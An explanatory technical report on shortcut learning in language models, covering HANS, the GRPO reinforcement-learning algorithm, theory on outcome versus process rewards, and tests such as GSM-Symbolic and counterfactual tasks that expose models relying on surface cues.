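# Shortcut learning in large language models: failure on unfamiliar problems, and whether reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought training remove it

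## Shortcuts, unfamiliar problems and how reasoning models are trained

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to learn a rule that gives the right answer on its training data by relying on a cue that does not hold in general. Such a rule is called a shortcut, while a method that gives the right answer on every instance of the task is called a procedure. An ordinary test usually does not reveal which one a system has learned, because the test problems come from the same source as the training data, where the cue works. The difference appears only when the problems change in a way that breaks the cue.

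Shortcut learning is an older subject than large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind today's chatbots, but it has taken a new form in reasoning models. These are language models trained further to write out long working, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. OpenAI released the first in 2024. In 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported that a reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. It also reported that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute had found such models using surface cues to solve visual puzzles. Specialists still disagree about how to reconcile the two findings.

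### Word overlap, and the general account

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the clearest example of a shortcut in language. It studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". A model can get this right by working out who saw whom, or just by noticing that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The word-overlap rule fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", because the words are the same but the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis.

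MNLI, the standard training set for the task, contained few examples that would push a model toward the harder method. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with full overlap in which the premise implied the second sentence and 261 in which it did not, so the overlap rule was right on about 89% of such pairs. Over half of the 261 exceptions had a negation only in the premise, and a model could handle those with a second crude rule about the word "not". The imbalance probably came from the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that they reused the premise's words to save effort.

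McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test in which the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer on half the pairs. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the overlap pairs in HANS, it scored 95% where the rule gave the right answer and 16% where it gave the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored zero on pairs that only swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they scored 75% on pairs where the first sentence implied the second and 77% on pairs where it didn't, so their errors did not favour the rule's answer as BERT's did.

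BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge HANS requires, since earlier work had found it good at subject-verb agreement, which requires some way of telling subjects from objects. It also scored almost perfectly on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size. But this removed the shortcut mostly for sentences similar to the added ones. On another group's overlap test, built from comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), retraining raised BERT's score from 28% to 73% on short misleading sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

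BERT's scores are historical and don't describe current models, though the same cue continued to affect models for a while after BERT. In *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024), GPT-4 ordinarily picked a planted irrelevant sentence in 21% of cases, but in 36% when that sentence shared words with the question. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the figures were 36% and 67%. Those models are now obsolete too, but the 2019 paper's method is still useful. Researchers can identify a cue, build problems where the cue and the procedure give different answers, and check whether the model's errors follow the cue.

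A year later, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) put such cases into one scheme. This paper is also from an earlier period, and most of its examples are image classifiers. It sorts the rules a network could learn by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on both but fail on examples from a different distribution, and the intended solution works on all three.

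Their toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to use position, so it scores well on new images with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes move. Nothing in the training data shows that shape is the right feature and position the wrong one; people supply that judgement. The same problem occurs with photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier can learn to rely on the grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

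Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. The data contain a cue, and a model trained to discriminate between classes learns whatever feature suffices, with no pressure to use the rest. More data of the same kind does not help, because the cow photographs still have grass in them. They also say that a good out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which draws its problems from a different distribution than the training data, should have a clear shift, a well-defined right answer, and problems that most current models struggle with. The last condition makes sense for finding faults, but tests that researchers picked because models fail them cannot show how often models fail.

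### Four kinds of error, five kinds of change

A wrong answer on an unfamiliar problem does not necessarily come from a shortcut. An example problem is "A hall has 4 rows of 6 seats, and 3 seats are empty. How many people are sitting down?" The answer is 21.

A model may have memorised the problem because it, or a close copy, was in the training data, which researchers call contamination. The model then reproduces "21". If the 6 becomes a 7, it still answers 21, but the right answer is now 25. Another model may have learned a shortcut, such as multiplying the first two numbers in the text and subtracting the third, because every training problem listed them in that order. This rule still gives the right answer when the 6 becomes a 7. But if the problem mentions the empty seats first ("3 seats are empty in a hall with 4 rows of 6"), the rule gives 3 × 4 − 6, which is 6 instead of 21.

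In an execution slip, the model has the right method but makes a mistake in carrying it out, such as writing 4 × 6 = 26. Slips vary between attempts, so a majority vote over several attempts tends to remove them, while a shortcut gives the same wrong answer each time. Longer calculations also give the model more chances to slip. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a 100-step calculation correctly only 37% of the time. To someone who sees only the final answers, this can look like a method that fails on long problems. Finally, the model may lack the skill. A model that cannot multiply fails on familiar and unfamiliar versions alike, whatever the order of the numbers.

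Real failures mix these causes. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested that year's leading models on mathematics problems of rising complexity, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The chains of thought often contained a correct solution early on, which the model sometimes abandoned as it repeatedly tried to correct itself. Abandoning a correct solution is neither a shortcut nor a missing skill, and the accuracy curve alone would not have revealed it.

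A test can also be unfamiliar in several ways, depending on how it differs from the training data, and a model may handle one kind of difference but fail on another.

| What changes | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ana had 12 apples and ate 5. How many are left? | Ana ate 5 of her 12 apples. How many remain? |
| Numbers | 48 − 23, with no number above 50 | 97 − 62 |
| Length | 48 − 23 | 48 − 23 − 6 − 11 − 2 |
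| Combination of skills | 48 − 23 and, separately, 6 × 7 | 6 × (48 − 23) |
| Strategy | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, term by term | 1 + 2 + … + 1,000,000, by pairing the first term with the last |

Sun and colleagues name the kinds of generalisation that the harder changes require. Exploratory generalisation is success on harder instances of a known skill, such as counting rectangles inside a dodecagon after training on octagons. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of known skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after separate training on divisors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials.

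Transformative generalisation is success on problems that need a new strategy. In one example, the training problems are to count the words that can be spelled from a small stock of letters, and counting case by case works. The test problem is to count the words of length *n* that can be spelled from three letters with *n* − 1 copies of each. Counting case by case no longer works, but there are 3ⁿ words of length *n* over three letters, and only the three that repeat a single letter throughout are ruled out, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Further training of Alibaba's Qwen models on such paired problems helped notably with exploratory generalisation, a little with compositional and hardly at all with transformative. A claim that a model "generalises out of distribution" therefore means little unless it specifies how the test problems differ from the training problems.

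### How a reasoning model gets its training

Training starts with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. In this report, the base model is the model as it stands before the later training being studied. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers show the model problems with written solutions, and training raises the probability of each token in those solutions. SFT trains the model by imitation, so it rewards text that resembles the given solution even if the model doesn't use the same method.

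Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). In the usual reinforcement-learning set-up for language models, a second network scores each answer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a simple checking function. For mathematics, the function compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs the program against test cases. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores the intermediate steps.

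The best-documented RLVR algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes a group of attempts at one problem. Each attempt *i* gets a reward *r*, and the algorithm turns it into an advantage, a measure of how the attempt compares with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

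Here *G* is the size of the group and "std" is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the hall problem and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for any other.

| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 6 = 24 seats, less the 3 empty ones | 21 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | 4 + 6 + 3 | 13 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 3 | Multiplies the first two numbers in the text, subtracts the third | 21 | 1 | +1.29 |
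| 4 | 4 × 6, ignores the empty seats | 24 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 | 4 × 6 = 26 (a slip), less 3 | 23 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 seats, less the 3 empty ones | 21 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 7 | 4 × 6 + 3 | 27 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 8 | 24 − 3 = 20 (a slip) | 20 | 0 | −0.77 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, which give the two values in the last column. The algorithm then makes every token of attempts 1, 3 and 6 more probable and every token of the other attempts less probable. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

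Attempt 3 used a shortcut and received the same reward as the two sound attempts. Attempt 8 used the right method but contained a slip, and it received the same reward as the nonsense in attempt 2. A process reward could in principle separate these cases, and it beat an outcome reward on DeepSeek's mathematics benchmarks. But it depends on a scorer that can recognise a bad step, and attempt 3 might well contain the same written line as attempt 1.

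If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the formula gives every attempt an advantage of zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) set a small minimum for it.) The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves, or from one it always solves by a shortcut.

DeepSeek applied the method on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a first model, R1-Zero, with GRPO straight after pre-training, without SFT. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The rewards depended only on the answer's correctness and format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained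 R1 itself in four stages: SFT on a few thousand readable examples, RLVR, SFT on a selection of the model's own outputs mixed with other material, and more reinforcement learning. R1 is no longer near the frontier, but the makers of the leading models keep their methods secret, and much of the published research starts from methods like R1's.

### Three answers

To say what such training changes, researchers need to know what the base model could already do. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. With *k* = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. With *k* in the hundreds it shows what a model can reach at all, however rarely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplies the standard way to estimate it. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* are correct, then

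$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong. The group above has *n* = 8 and *c* = 3, so its pass@1 is 0.375 and its pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, about 0.93. One of those successes came from the shortcut, and pass@k counts it like any other, which is one reason why researchers dispute what the measure shows.

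One answer to the main question is that reinforcement learning replaces shortcuts with procedures. DeepSeek's researchers come close to saying this in their account of R1-Zero. They rewarded only results, yet the model's chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, though nobody had demonstrated either in that training. They think imitation limits a model to the level of its human examples, and reinforcement learning removes that limit. The model's AIME score rose substantially, but a score on competition problems after training on mathematics problems is not enough to tell how the model solved them. If reinforcement learning does replace shortcuts with procedures, the gains should carry over to longer problems, new combinations and changed rules.

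The second answer is that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. DeepSeek's earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath*, leans toward this view. It reports that GRPO improved the model's score when its most common answer counts, but not its pass@k score. The paper concludes that training moved correct answers up among those the model was already likely to give, and did not add to its fundamental capabilities. On this view, the base model already contains both the procedure and the shortcut, and training changes how likely the model is to use each.

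The third answer is that the result depends on what the training problems reward. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) contains a theorem to this effect. The theorem assumes that, on the training problems, the procedure's answer doesn't help predict the reward once the shortcut's answer is known, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Under these assumptions, there is a solution to outcome training that uses the shortcut and gets as much reward as the procedure would. In the hall example, the first assumption holds if every training problem lists its numbers in the same order, but fails if the order varies. The theorem proves that such a solution exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. BERT's recovery on HANS fits this third answer, though BERT learned from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning.

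## What theory says about when training favours a shortcut

The third answer has the most explicit theory behind it. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* treats every input as a mixture of a causal feature *C*, a shortcut feature *S* and irrelevant noise. In the hall problem, *C* is the structure of the problem (rows times seats, less the empty ones) and *S* is the order of the numbers in the text. In this notation, the two assumptions of the paper's main theorem are:

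$$R \perp C \mid S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{opt}}(S) \ll \mathcal{C}_{\text{opt}}(C)$$

The first is the assumption that *C* does not help predict the reward *R* once *S* is known. In the second, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of examples a network needs to learn a feature from random starting weights. The theorem shows that a solution using *S* alone exists and that its internal representation contains no information about *C* beyond what *S* already carries.

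This conclusion depends largely on the paper's assumptions. Anything computed from *S* alone contains no more information about *C* than *S* does, so that part is true by definition. The further claim that training prefers this solution depends on the second assumption, which is about networks with random weights. Reinforcement learning, however, starts from a model that has already learned a good deal of arithmetic in pre-training, and for that model the procedure may not be much harder to learn than the shortcut.

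For mathematics problems, the first assumption holds only if the cue works on every training problem. *C* determines the right answer, so if *C* adds nothing once *S* is known, *S* must determine the right answer too. Real data rarely contain a cue this reliable. Even the word-overlap rule in MNLI was right on only about 89% of the pairs it applied to. The paper mentions an approximate version of the theorem but doesn't work out how the result weakens as the cue fails more often.

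A second theorem concerns the amount of data. Suppose a model uses *S* and nothing else. Let *η* be the share of the OOD test problems on which the shortcut agrees with the procedure, and let *δ* be the lowest average loss the shortcut can have on the rest. Then

$$\text{OOD risk} \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

If 40% of the test problems mention the empty seats first, and the order rule is wrong on all of them, then *η* is 0.6, *δ* is 1 and the error rate is at least 40%. The bound does not depend on the number of training problems, so adding a million more hall problems in the usual order would leave it unchanged. The bound is correct, but it nearly restates its premise, since a model that uses only the shortcut will fail wherever the shortcut fails. It gives no reason to think that a model would keep using only *S* if the cue failed on the added problems.

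According to the third theorem, process rewards exclude shortcuts that cannot produce valid intermediate steps, because a reward for each step makes them a losing strategy. The paper argues that shortcuts cannot produce such steps because they jump from question to answer, but the order rule for the hall problem can. The argument is more plausible for long derivations, where a model would have to fake many lines that each follow from the one before. The paper also argues that the scorer can be imperfect as long as its shortcuts fail on different problems from the model's, but doesn't test this.

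### The Counterfactual MATH experiment

In the paper's main experiment, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, each under a false rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They discarded the unsolvable problems, which left 472. They then tested three models, each trained once with outcome rewards and once with process rewards. The scores are averages over five runs.

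| Model | Reward | Standard rules | Changed rules | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 |

Process rewards made a large difference on the changed rules and very little on the standard ones. The outcome-trained models often restated the new rule in their chain of thought and then calculated in the standard order anyway. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal states, using problems in which, for example, "+" stood for multiplication. In the outcome-trained models, the probes identified the symbol almost perfectly but the operation it stood for only at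 about chance. In the process-trained models, the probes could identify the operation in layers 16 to 24. These probing results come from a single run per model.

This is weak evidence that outcome training caused the gap. The "shortcut" here is the standard order of operations, which the models learned in pre-training. The paper gives no scores from before either kind of reward training, so the models might already have had the same 30-point gap. It also doesn't describe the training problems or how it scored the steps, so the process-trained models may have had more practice at following unusual rules.

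The paper also suggests that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts, because the gap under outcome rewards was wider for the larger Qwen model. But the larger model also did better on the changed problems (43.6% against 38.1%), and its gap was wider only because its lead on the standard problems was even greater. Under process rewards, the larger model had the smaller gap.

### Imperfect cues can still win

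Experiments with simple classifiers show that a model can learn a shortcut from an imperfect cue, even when another input always gives the right label. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always gave the right label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but scored below 40% on a test in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time.

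This happens because the standard loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, so training drifts toward the smallest weights that separate the two classes by a given margin. Since the cue is ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the reliable input. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the cue for most of the examples and memorises the noise in the hundred or so exceptions. When Puli and colleagues switched to loss functions that penalise margins above a certain size, models relied less on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks.

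Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In their synthetic data, the more predictive feature was right 90% of the time, but nonlinear networks relied more on a less predictive feature once it was sufficiently amplified. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In images, a network likewise relied more on a large circle than on a small square that predicted the label better.

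Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because the data of Hermann and colleagues had no noise inputs that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions. A later paper, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), found that a cue became more available when it correlated better with the label.

All of these are classifiers trained on labels, which provide the right answer for every example regardless of what the model would have answered. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own attempts.

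### A model with two strategies

Suppose that a model solves each problem either by the procedure, with probability *p*, or by the shortcut. A single adjustable number *θ*, the logit, sets the probability through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the procedure earns an average reward of *r*ₚ on the training problems and the shortcut earns *r*ₛ, then the expected reward is *J* = *p r*ₚ + (1 − *p*) *r*ₛ, and its gradient is

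$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p\,(1-p)\,(r_p - r_s)$$

Suppose the model starts with *p* = 0.01 and the procedure is always right. If the shortcut is right on 90% of the training problems, the gradient is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099. This is small but positive, so training with exact gradients will eventually replace the shortcut. If the shortcut is always right, the gradient is zero and the model stays where it started. Training then favours neither the shortcut nor the procedure, and the shortcut survives because the model began with it.

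The next table shows how long the change takes with exact gradients and a step size of 1.

| Shortcut right on | Gradient at *p* = 0.01 | Steps from *p* = 0.01 to 0.5 | Steps from *p* = 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training problems | 0 | never | never |
| 99% | 0.000099 | about 10,800 | about 1,330 |
| 90% | 0.00099 | about 1,080 | about 130 |
| 50% | 0.00495 | about 220 | about 27 |

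Real training has to estimate the gradient from samples, which makes the procedure harder to learn. In a group of eight attempts, the procedure appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Even then, GRPO gets no learning signal if the shortcut also solves the problem, because all eight rewards are equal. Only the 10% of problems where the cue fails can help, so about 0.8% of all groups contain a useful contrast. In such a group with one success, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so GRPO weights a rare success heavily when one is sampled.

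More training can partly make up for this. In a run as large as R1-Zero's, a useful group would appear about once every two steps, or about 4,900 times in total. If the cue failed on only one problem in a thousand, there would be about 49 useful groups in the whole run.

So far we have assumed that the procedure always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that it involves a long calculation and slips reduce its success rate to 85%, while the shortcut is still right 90% of the time. The reward gap is now −0.05, so training pushes the model toward the shortcut. The shortcut only has to be right more often than the model's attempts at the procedure, so this happens even when the cue is imperfect and both strategies are equally easy to learn.

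Training problems on which the cue works therefore don't help remove the shortcut, however many there are. The useful problems are those on which the cue fails and which are short enough for the model to complete the procedure without a mistake. Raising *p* beforehand, for instance by SFT on worked solutions, also helps. In the table, starting from *p* = 0.1 instead of 0.01 cuts the time to about an eighth.

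In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that short training problems can determine whether a simple one-layer model learns to work step by step. In their task, the model gets a starting point on one of two chains of arrows and must name that chain's last point, and the reward depends only on the final answer. If a fixed share of the training problems start near the end, the model learns to follow the arrows one at a time, and it can then do so from any distance. If every problem starts far from the end, the model barely changes, even over a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. From so far away, a model that still wanders between the chains reaches either end about equally often, so the reward hardly depends on whether any single step was right.

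They found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model scored 52.9% on new problems of that difficulty. After training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15, it scored 96.2%. It still scored 91.6% when the mix stopped at 10, but training only on very easy problems did not work.

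This is good evidence that an outcome reward can lead a model to learn a procedure, but weaker evidence about shortcuts. The proof assumes a model that already slightly favours following the arrows, and the rival strategies that Ran-Milo and colleagues construct are slow, indirect ways of reaching the right answer rather than cues that fail on other problems. Training on easy problems won't discourage a shortcut that also solves them.

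### What written steps add

A model may also rely on a shortcut because it has too few layers to carry out the full procedure. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but when each step depends on the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete before producing a token. This limit doesn't increase for problems that need more steps.

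A chain of thought gets around the limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, which can build on the result so far. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer that answers without a chain of thought cannot simulate every finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols one by one and updates its state) or decide in general whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.

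If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve few problems that it couldn't solve without them. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The positive results assume a slightly modified architecture.

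Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in a different way in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They show that a transformer with *T* written steps can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with *T* gates can, since it can write down the value of one gate at each step. They also trained small transformers to combine a long series of permutations of five objects, which is like tracking five cups through many shuffles. The models could solve the task with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing.

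Li and colleagues tested whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more information during training. They trained other models with the same intermediate results as extra targets, but did not let them write the results down and read them back. Those models did not solve the permutation task.

### Expressing a procedure and learning it

These results concern what a network could compute with the right weights, and don't show that training will find those weights. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the models learned from correct chains of thought that the researchers had designed by hand, which an outcome reward doesn't provide.

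In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to simulate 19 finite-state machines on sequences of 100 symbols, without writing out intermediate steps. They call a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than the problem has steps, even if it is right on every input. They prove that such solutions always exist, and that for many machines the number of layers need not grow with the length of the sequence. Training also found accurate shortcuts, with the best of 20 runs for every machine scoring over 99% on new sequences from the training distribution.

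Many of these solutions were also shortcuts in the ordinary sense. The simplest machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A transformer can do this exactly, at a given length, with a single layer that counts the 1s and then works out whether the count is odd. The trained models apparently did count, but the training sequences were random, with 1s and 0s equally likely, so nearly all of them contained between 35 and 65 ones. When the researchers made 1s much rarer or more common, accuracy fell, and on longer sequences it fell sharply. The models had learned to tell odd from even only for the counts they had seen, which their nearly perfect training scores did not reveal.

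Liu and colleagues fixed this failure by training transformers to write out the machine's state after each symbol and building in a bias toward attending to recent tokens, so that each new state depended mainly on the last one. These models kept perfect accuracy on unfamiliar mixtures of 1s and 0s and on longer sequences. But the researchers had supplied the right steps, and the bias steered the models toward using them. A model trained on outcomes has to discover useful steps for itself, and it earns the same reward if it writes them down but takes its answer from a cue.

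## How released models do on altered and enlarged versions of familiar problems

Liu and colleagues exposed the shortcuts in their small transformers by changing the mix of symbols and lengthening the sequences. Researchers test released language models in similar ways, by altering a familiar problem or by enlarging a familiar puzzle until the model fails. But Liu and colleagues generated their own training data, whereas nobody outside the company that trained a released model knows exactly what its training data contained.

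### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. It is so popular that some of its test problems may have ended up in training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-problem test. The new numbers stayed close to the original range, so the arithmetic was about as easy as before.

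Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87% on the originals to an average of 79.1%, and its scores on the best and worst versions differed by more than 12 points. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation for the drop and interpreted the spread between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning.

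The spread in Gemma's scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that used the right procedure every time and slipped at random would vary at least as much. If such a model solves each problem with probability 0.79, independently of the others, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4.1 points. Gemma's measured standard deviation was 3.0 points.

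Researchers also disagree about whether the drop is statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's original score as exact and found a significant drop for nearly all models. Ivanova and colleagues replied that the original score is itself an estimate from 100 problems, and they found no significant drops in their analysis. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this result follows from the other group's assumptions, which they don't share. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%.

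The researchers then made the problems longer. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that gets cheaper after ten minutes. The first extension adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the second adds a discount on large bills. The last column of the table shows a different change, an added clause that doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
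|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The small models got worse faster with each added clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues read this as a sign of pattern matching, though they note that one clause can add more than one step of reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, Phi-3.5 did slightly better on new problems of that kind but worse on problems with two extra clauses. But by late 2024 o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, did no worse on the longer problems than on the basic ones.

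### An irrelevant clause

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops. Here is one of the problems with and without its extra clause, slightly reworded.

| Version | Problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? | 190 |
| Altered | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? | 190 |

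Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B answered 185 because they subtracted the five small kiwis. Turning every number in the text into an operation works on ordinary school problems, where every number usually matters, but it produces this wrong answer here. The kiwi problem is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than a general fall in accuracy is. o1-preview made a similar mistake when it had to calculate the current cost of some school supplies in a problem that also mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. It took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

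Worked examples mostly did not correct this. When the researchers showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, several models' scores hardly changed, although some weaker models improved a lot. With examples that did contain irrelevant clauses, Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Some of the altered problems are less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. People normally assume that a question mentions a condition for a reason, so some would probably give the same answer. Human scores, like those for HANS, would help separate shortcuts from reasonable misreadings.

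Adding the irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points and o1-preview's by about 15, roughly half as much. We can't attribute the difference to reinforcement learning alone, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Both models are two years old, so we can't infer from their scores how often current models make this mistake.

### Changed rules and unlikely answers

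An alteration can also keep the look of a problem but change the rule behind it. In base nine, for example, 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks with changed conditions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, all leading models at the time. They also included a simpler check that the model had understood the changed condition.

The models did much worse under the changed conditions than under the usual ones, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension check, so misreading the instructions doesn't explain its failures. Most scores were still above chance, so the models had some general ability at the tasks. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the models as relying on narrow procedures that do not transfer easily between contexts.

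R. Thomas McCoy, who led the HANS study, and his colleagues looked for a cue that should affect every language model. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they predicted that a network trained to continue Internet text would be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a simple cipher, such as one that moves every letter 12 places along the alphabet and turns "stay" into "efmk". Decoding takes the same steps for every message, so a model that follows the procedure should do equally well on likely and unlikely messages.

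Their experiments with models from 2023 supported the prediction. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely ones. Its accuracy also depended on the likelihood of the answer when it reversed lists of words, decoded Pig Latin and swapped certain words with their neighbours. It tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

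The same researchers tested models on common and rare versions of the same tasks. Ciphers that shift letters by 13 places, for example, are common on the Internet, but 12-place shifts are rare. People usually form acronyms from the first letter of each word and rarely from the second. Earlier models did much worse on many of the rare versions, but o1-preview did about equally well on both, scoring 100% and 99.9% on the two acronym versions.

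The gap between common and rare versions of these tasks came back for o1-preview, the first reasoning model, when the researchers made the problems harder. The model was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when all the words began with "i". It also did better on the common cipher than on the rare one when the message was unlikely text.

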